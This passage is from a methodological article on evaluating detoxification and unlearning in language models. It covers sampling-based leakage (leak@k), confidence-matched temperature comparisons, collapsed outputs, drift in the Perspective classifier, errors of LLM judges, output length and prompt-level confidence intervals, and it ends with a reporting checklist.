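|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 45 | – | – |
| Selective edit | 37 | −0.012 | +0.078 |
| All weights changed | 22 | −0.143 | +0.975 |

When all the weights changed, the model solved half as many problems, but the tokens of the correct final answer became about 2.7 times more likely (geometric mean). Zhou and colleagues conclude that neither the number of correct solutions nor the likelihood of the final answer is enough to judge unlearning. Even after the selective edit, the reference solution became less likely in all eight problems that the model could no longer solve, but the final answer did not become less likely in any of them.

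This is probably because the final answer comes at the end of the reference solution, so under teacher forcing the model has already received the correct working. When it generates its own solution, it has to produce that working first, and the edit made this harder. Loss on toxic text could be misleading in the same way if researchers measured it only on the insult at the end of a hostile passage.

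## What a sampling test must control for

A toxicity rate can fall for reasons that have little to do with toxicity. The edited model may have become more confident or started producing incoherent text, or the classifier may have changed between the two measurements. A sampling test is more direct than a loss test only if researchers rule out these causes.

### Text that greedy decoding misses

Greedy decoding hides any unwanted output that is less likely than some harmless alternative. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested models after unlearning and found that those that seemed to have forgotten facts under greedy decoding often stated them when sampled many times.

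Their measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing of *k* answers. If each answer either reveals the fact or doesn't, this is the chance that at least one of *k* answers reveals it. Drawing exactly *k* answers and checking them gives an unbiased but noisy estimate. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead draw a larger number *n*, count the *c* answers that reveal the fact, and calculate

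$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* answers that contain no leak. Suppose one of five answers leaks and *k* is 2. Six of the ten possible pairs contain no leak, so the estimate is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Using the observed rate of 20 per cent as *p* in 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ would give 0.36, and this shortcut gives estimates that are too low on average.

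The table shows results for Llama 3.2 1B on TOFU, the questions about fictitious people. The results use 200 answers per question, sampled at temperature 1 with no tokens excluded. BLUR-NPO and LoUK are other unlearning methods. RULE, the paper's own method, repeatedly samples from the model during training and adds any leaking answers to the texts the model should forget.

| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
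|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Retrained without the facts | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.602 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

After NPO, at least one of 128 answers revealed the fact for about three-quarters of the questions. But the same was true for 62.2% of questions with the retrained model, which was not trained on the facts, presumably because of lucky guesses and lenient scoring. The NPO model's rate was 4 points higher than the retrained model's with one answer per question and 12 points higher with 128. The number of answers can also change how methods rank, since LoUK leaks less than BLUR-NPO with one answer but more with 128.

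A toxicity test needs a similar baseline because a classifier's mistakes also accumulate. If a classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless outputs, a model that is never toxic has a 72 per cent chance of being flagged at least once in 128 outputs.

Sampling finds so much more than greedy decoding partly because one unlikely token can make the rest of an answer likely. In an example from Reisizadeh and colleagues, once sampling picks the token "1", the model gives a much higher probability to the tokens "3" and "years", which complete the sensitive answer. The same can happen with an insult. If its first token has a probability of 0.03, and the remaining tokens have a combined probability of 0.9 once the first is chosen, greedy decoding may never produce the insult. Sampling will produce it 2.7 per cent of the time, which gives a 97 per cent chance of seeing it at least once in 128 outputs.

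Top-p affected leakage more than temperature did. With *p* = 0.2, leakage hardly grew with the number of answers, even at temperature 1. This makes sense because whenever the most probable token has a probability of at least 0.2, that setting excludes every other token and sampling becomes greedy.

Greedy decoding doesn't always give a lower average toxicity than sampling. In *DecodingTrust* (2023), GPT-4's toxicity score on about 1,200 highly toxic prompts was 0.17 with greedy decoding and 0.16 with sampling. Prompts on which greedy decoding always produces toxic text can offset those on which it never does. A greedy test can therefore get the average about right and still miss every prompt on which toxic text is possible but less likely than harmless text.

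### Comparison at equal confidence

Changing the temperature changes the toxicity rate, so an edit that makes a model more confident can change it too. In *Leashing the Inner Demons*, Xu, He and colleagues (2022) measured how temperature affected toxicity in GPT-2 Large and CTRL, another early model, using 5,000 creative-writing prompts and the 5,000 most toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. On the writing prompts, a lower temperature made the outputs less toxic, because toxic words were mostly among the least likely. Raising *p* in top-p sampling did not make GPT-2's outputs more toxic until *p* reached 0.9. On the toxic prompts the trends reversed, because toxic words were now among the most likely.

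An edit that merely sharpened GPT-2's predictions would thus look like successful detoxification on ordinary prompts. To separate the two effects, a researcher can compare the edited model with the original at a temperature that makes them equally confident:

1. Feed both models the same ordinary text and calculate the average entropy of their next-token distributions.
2. Find the temperature *T*\* at which the original model's average entropy on that text equals the edited model's at temperature 1.
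3. Sample from the original model at a range of temperatures that includes *T*\*, and plot its toxicity rate against its entropy.

If *R*₀(*T*) is the original model's toxicity rate at temperature *T* and *R*₁ is the edited model's rate at temperature 1, the edit earns credit only for

$$R_0(T^*) - R_1.$$

Suppose the toxicity rate falls from 8 to 5 per cent after an edit, but the original model at *T*\* = 0.9 already has a rate of 6.5 per cent. Half of the improvement then comes from confidence, and a developer could have achieved it by lowering the temperature. On toxic prompts, sharpening may instead raise the rate. If sharpening alone would have raised it from 40 to 44 per cent and the edited model stays at 40, the edit has prevented a rise of 4 percentage points. Researchers therefore need a separate curve for each kind of prompt.

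This comparison follows from how temperature works, but it isn't an established test. It requires measuring both models' entropy on the same ordinary text. At any fixed position, a higher temperature always gives higher entropy, so only one *T*\* makes the entropies match. Toxic prompts are unsuitable for this matching because a successful edit may lower entropy there by removing insults from the likely options, and matching would then make that suppression look like an effect of confidence.

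The curve should also stop before the text becomes incoherent. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025) describes a simple simulation in which entropy rises gradually with temperature while the model varies its choice among sensible tokens, then sharply once it starts to pick nonsense. The paper finds similar entropy curves in real models. Above the temperature where the sharp rise begins, the toxicity rate may be low only because the model no longer writes sentences.

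### Broken text with a perfect score

An edit can break a model in the same way. In *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, Beniwal and Singh (2026) looked for the layers of a model that respond most differently to toxic and neutral text, then slightly changed the weights in those layers. They tested five models of 1 to 3 billion parameters and judged the outputs with two classifiers, Llama Guard and PolyGuard. The table shows some of their PolyGuard toxicity rates and WikiText perplexities.

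| Model | Layers edited | Strength | Toxicity rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 10 | 2 | 44.6% → 29.8% | 17.6 → 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 10 | 5 | 44.8% → 38.2% | 18.2 → 35.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5 | 5 | 37.8% → 32.2% | 22.2 → 24.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10 | 20 | 39.8% → 0% | 22.2 → 9,297 |

The last edit has the lowest toxicity rate, zero, but its benign loss rose by 6 nats per token, and Beniwal and Singh attribute the zero to incoherent outputs. Incoherent text doesn't always score low, either. The same settings raised Gemma 2 2B's perplexity from 30 to 1,745, and its toxicity rate, as measured by PolyGuard, rose by 21 points.

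Reisizadeh and colleagues saw a similar false success when they tested a model on hazardous biology questions after NPO. Its leakage stayed at zero no matter how many answers they sampled, because the answers were gibberish. Milder damage is harder to notice. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four chat models 876 harmful requests at four temperatures. The rate of full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0 per cent, but Larsen warns that this may only reflect less coherent answers.

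Loss on benign text reveals a collapse like Llama's but can miss one that happens only after toxic prompts, as with the jointly fine-tuned GPT-2 in Li and colleagues' experiments. Researchers therefore also need to check the outputs. Welbl and colleagues asked raters whether each output was grammatical, comprehensible and consistent with its prompt. None of these ratings differed from the original model's by more than 4 per cent, which is good evidence that the filters hadn't reduced toxicity by breaking the model.

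A sampling test needs a separate measure of repetition, because repetitive text can be grammatical. In Xu and colleagues' tests on writing prompts, the steering method PPLM lowered GPT-2 Large's average toxicity from 21.6 to 18.7 on a 100-point scale, but it also lowered a score for the diversity of the text from 54 to 13. Welbl and colleagues removed PPLM's repetitive outputs before the human ratings. This is reasonable if researchers report how many outputs they removed, because removing them can change the toxicity rate. If 20 of 1,000 outputs are toxic and 600 others are broken, the rate is 2 per cent of all outputs but 5 per cent of the usable ones.

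Researchers should also count empty answers and refusals separately, because a model that refuses to continue harmless sentences gets a lower toxicity rate but is less useful.

### A classifier that changes

Even if both models write well, a change in the classifier can create an apparent improvement or hide a real one. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) rescored old texts with Perspective. The number of prompts scored as toxic in RealToxicityPrompts had fallen by almost half since 2020, from 21,744 to 11,676.

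The changes also affected comparisons between models. HELM, a public benchmark, had tested 37 models at different times, using the version of Perspective then running. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the outputs, 24 models changed places in the ranking by toxicity rate. One OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd, with the least toxic models ranked first. For the detoxification method UDDIA, expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2 to 23.6 per cent within months of publication for the same outputs. Someone who tested a new method in 2023 and compared it with an older method's published figure could have reported a 10-point improvement that came entirely from changes in Perspective.

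A researcher who divides results by whether the prompt was toxic must rescore the prompts as well as the outputs, because many prompts that counted as toxic in 2020 no longer do. Pozzobon and colleagues found that models looked less toxic when prompts kept their old labels than when the same version of the scorer rated both prompts and outputs. They advise publishing all outputs with the date of scoring, and treating any old result without published outputs as not comparable.

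Perspective is still running in early December 2026 but will close at the end of the month. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access after February and offers no help with moving to another service. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which will let researchers compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same texts. They recommend the archive only for such historical comparisons.

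No classifier fully replaces Perspective. For new studies, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with public weights reported alongside them. Detoxify has public weights, but it covers seven languages to Perspective's 18 and, according to its documentation, scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's intent. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the underlying model without renaming it. Studies that use Llama Guard have to publish both the version and the prompt, because the prompt defines harm.

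### False alarms after strong detoxification

A fixed classifier can become less accurate as the model it scores becomes less toxic. Welbl and colleagues had at least three people rate each of 300 outputs per model. On average, human ratings fell along with Perspective's scores, so the interventions did reduce toxicity. But among outputs that Perspective scored above 0.75, people found far fewer toxic than the scores implied, and the gap widened with stronger interventions. With the strongest interventions, most of the outputs that Perspective rated as very likely toxic were false positives. The word "gay" appeared in 30 per cent of the outputs that scored above 0.5 from the most strictly filtered model.

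Some of this is simple arithmetic. Let TPR be the share of toxic outputs that a judge flags and FPR the share of harmless outputs that it flags by mistake. If the true toxicity rate is *R*, the measured rate is

$$R_{\text{judge}} = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,R.$$

Suppose a classifier flags 90 per cent of toxic outputs and 2 per cent of harmless ones. If an edit cuts the true rate of toxic outputs from 20 to 1 per cent, the measured rate falls only from 19.6 to 2.9 per cent, and the share of flags that are false alarms rises from 8 to 69 per cent.

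A researcher who knows the two error rates can correct the estimate by solving the equation for *R*. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use the same equation to test whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. They estimate the error rates from a small set of outputs with human labels, apply the judge to a much larger set, and require a lower measured rate to allow for the uncertainty from both sets. Their test data included Jigsaw's toxic comments. The method can detect a safe model more reliably than the human labels alone, but only if the judge is accurate enough. Having to estimate the error rates greatly reduces its statistical power.

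This problem is greatest when toxicity is rare. With human labels for 100 harmless outputs, a false positive rate of 2 per cent has a standard error of 1.4 points, which is larger than the 1 per cent rate in the example. Reducing the standard error to 0.2 points would take 4,900 labels. People can label fewer outputs if they check most of the high-scoring ones and a random sample of the rest, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Welbl and colleagues similarly showed raters extra high-scoring outputs and corrected for it.

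The correction also needs separate error rates for the original and edited models, because an edit can change the kind of harmless text that gets flagged as toxic. False alarms can vary with dialect, for example. After the strictest filtering, Perspective still flagged at least one output as toxic for 22 per cent of prompts in African-American English, against 14 per cent for prompts in White-aligned English. Human raters saw no clear difference, with average toxicity of 0.02 and 0.04 and standard errors about as large as the averages.

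Human raters don't agree perfectly either. Welbl and colleagues' raters scored 0.48 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. A study therefore needs several raters per output and should report how often they disagree.

### Language models as judges

Many researchers now use a large language model as the judge, but the evidence for doing so is mixed. *Chain of Risk* (2026) compared two LLM judges with three people on 80 examples of model reasoning and answers. The judges agreed with the people at least as well as the people agreed with each other, giving exactly the same score on a five-point scale about 85 per cent of the time.

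In a larger check of 500 responses, *SARSteer* (2025) found 91 per cent agreement between a judge and human annotators. The judge labelled only 3 unsafe responses as safe, but it labelled 43 safe responses as unsafe, a false positive rate of 14 per cent. At that rate, a completely safe model could appear to give unsafe responses 14 per cent of the time. The paper argues that this bias can only understate the benefit of its method, which holds if the judge makes the same proportion of mistakes before and after the intervention. But sensitive topics triggered the false positives, so if a method makes the model avoid those topics, the drop in false positives will look like a drop in harm.

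*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges, including GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on translations and paraphrases of the same responses. A reliable judge should give each version the same verdict. The judges were more consistent on violence, crime and similar subjects than on advice in fields such as finance, which is mildly reassuring for using them to judge toxicity.

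Their results also show why raw agreement is a poor measure of a judge's reliability. On whether financial and similar advice was safe, the judge Command A gave the same verdict across languages 98.7 per cent of the time, but its alpha was only 0.09. Nearly all its verdicts were "safe", and two judges that each flagged a random 1 per cent of responses would agree 98 per cent of the time. Toxic outputs are similarly rare after a strong edit, so high agreement is weak evidence of reliability unless the researcher also reports TPR and FPR or a measure that corrects for chance.

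Using two judges helps expose such problems. In Beniwal and Singh's study, Llama Guard flagged 4.4 per cent of the unedited TinyLlama's outputs and PolyGuard flagged 44.6 per cent. When they edited the attention layers, toxicity fell according to Llama Guard but rose according to PolyGuard. They suggest that PolyGuard also penalises refusals and evasive answers. A researcher using only one judge could have reached either conclusion, depending on which judge they chose, and only human ratings could have settled which was right.

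### The same classifier for training and testing

Agreement between judges is less informative if one of them was used to build the edit. Suppose 10 per cent of a model's outputs are toxic, and a filter discards everything that a classifier flags. If the classifier misses one toxic output in ten and flags no non-toxic ones, 1.1 per cent of the remaining outputs are toxic, but the same classifier will measure a toxicity rate of zero.

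Welbl and colleagues filtered finished outputs with a separately trained classifier and tested them with Perspective, which avoided using the same classifier for both. To filter the training data, however, they deliberately used Perspective because it matched the automatic test most closely. Their human ratings are therefore especially important for the models trained on filtered data.

Hartmann and colleagues describe the same circularity across the field, where researchers used Perspective to label datasets, filter training text and then evaluate the resulting models. Switching to another classifier doesn't fully solve this if both were trained on the same labels, as Perspective and Detoxify largely were. A test classifier should be trained on different data, and people should check a sample of its classifications.

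### Output length and prompts

Longer outputs have more chances to include toxic text. If each token has a 0.1 per cent chance of starting an insult, 2 per cent of 20-token outputs will contain one, but 9.5 per cent of 100-token outputs will. An edit that shortens replies can therefore lower the toxicity rate without making an insult less likely at any given token.

Welbl and colleagues repeated their tests with outputs of up to 100 tokens and removed any unfinished sentence at the end of each output. The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 outputs was toxic.

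| Model | Toxic prompts, 20 tokens | Toxic prompts, up to 100 | Non-toxic prompts, 20 tokens | Non-toxic prompts, up to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Strictest training filter | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

On non-toxic prompts, the filter reduced the figure by 61 per cent in the short test and by 89 per cent in the longer one. Perspective's scores also agreed better with human ratings on the longer outputs. Output length can also change comparisons between groups. In *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (2022), GPT-2's outputs were 18 times as toxic for one religious group as for another after 10 tokens, but 3.8 times after 40.

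A classifier may not score the whole output. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, and its documentation didn't mention this. Perspective could have missed an insult near the end of a 200-token reply.

The choice of prompts can matter more than any of these settings. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with its instruction-tuned version. On toxic prompts, the base model's toxicity figure was 98.8 per cent and the tuned model's was 62.8 per cent. On non-toxic prompts, the figures were 20.3 and 2.6 per cent. Tuning appears to remove about a third of the toxicity or nearly nine-tenths of it, depending on the prompts. The paper defines its figure loosely, as an average score reported as a percentage, so the numbers are useful only for comparing these models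 with each other.

The wording around a prompt has a similar effect. In *DecodingTrust*, changing the template raised GPT-4's toxicity score on the same prompts from 0.17 to 0.76. Researchers should choose prompts and templates before seeing any results, exclude any used to build the edit, and report results for toxic and non-toxic prompts separately.

### Intervals that count prompts

Outputs from the same prompt aren't independent, so a margin of error based on the number of outputs is too small. If a study draws *k* outputs from each prompt and ρ is the correlation between outputs from the same prompt, the variance of the toxicity rate is larger than for independent outputs by a factor of

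$$1 + (k-1)\rho.$$

If a test uses 500 prompts with 10 outputs each, and outputs from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size falls by a factor of 3.7, from 5,000 to about 1,350. At a toxicity rate of 5 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error is then 1.2 percentage points, compared with 0.6 if all the outputs were independent. Drawing 100 outputs from each prompt would raise the effective sample size only to about 1,630, so adding prompts is a better use of computation.

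Larsen used the prompt as the unit of analysis when estimating how consistently models refuse harmful requests. Each model answered every request 20 times, and Larsen counted the requests on which the verdict ever changed. For Llama 3.1 8B, it changed on 27.3 per cent of requests, with a 95 per cent interval of 24.4 to 30.3 based on the 876 requests, not the 17,520 answers. For averages, Larsen used the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws prompts at random with replacement, keeping all the outputs of each prompt together, and recalculates the average each time. The middle 95 per cent of these averages form the interval.

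The bootstrap can also compare an original model with an edited one. A researcher gives both models the same prompts, takes the difference in toxicity rate for each prompt, and resamples those differences. Variation between prompts that affects both models equally then cancels out. If neither model produces any toxic text, the bootstrap gives a meaningless interval from zero to zero. The 3/*n* bound still works, with *n* as the number of prompts.

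One output from each of many prompts is enough to estimate an overall rate, but a claim about a particular prompt, or about the worst of *k* outputs, needs repeated sampling. In Larsen's tests, the verdict on a single answer from Llama at temperature 1 matched the verdict from repeated sampling on 90 per cent of requests. Even with greedy decoding, verdicts changed on 5 to 12 per cent of requests, depending on the model, because of small rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistency in the judge. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, so abusive language may be more predictable. Overall rates are steadier because changes on individual prompts largely cancel in the average. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) repeated its refusal test three times on 26 models and found little variation in their overall rates.

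Small differences warrant caution in any case. Beniwal and Singh, for example, report a toxicity rate for the unedited Llama 3.2 of 37.8 per cent in one row and 39.8 per cent in another. None of these intervals covers how much the edit varies from one training run to the next, which a researcher can estimate by repeating the training a few times.

### What to report

A study that claims to have made a model less toxic should give:

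1. The prompts, their source and number, any system prompt or template, and separate results for toxic and non-toxic prompts.
2. The temperature, top-p or top-k setting, maximum length and treatment of unfinished sentences, with the toxicity rate under the settings that users will have. Where a single bad output matters, add the chance of at least one in *k*.
3. The original model's toxicity rate over a range of temperatures, and the comparison at equal entropy.
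4. The shares of outputs that are incoherent, repetitive, empty or refusals, and the toxicity rate both with and without them.
5. The judge's version, threshold and prompt, and the date of scoring, with outputs from both models scored together. A second judge should have no connection with the edit, and human labels should give error rates for each model.
6. An interval for the difference between the models that treats the prompt as the unit, and the number of training runs.
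7. Toxic loss and benign loss as supporting measures, with the benign text partly from the same source as the toxic references, and both losses before and after refitting the temperature.
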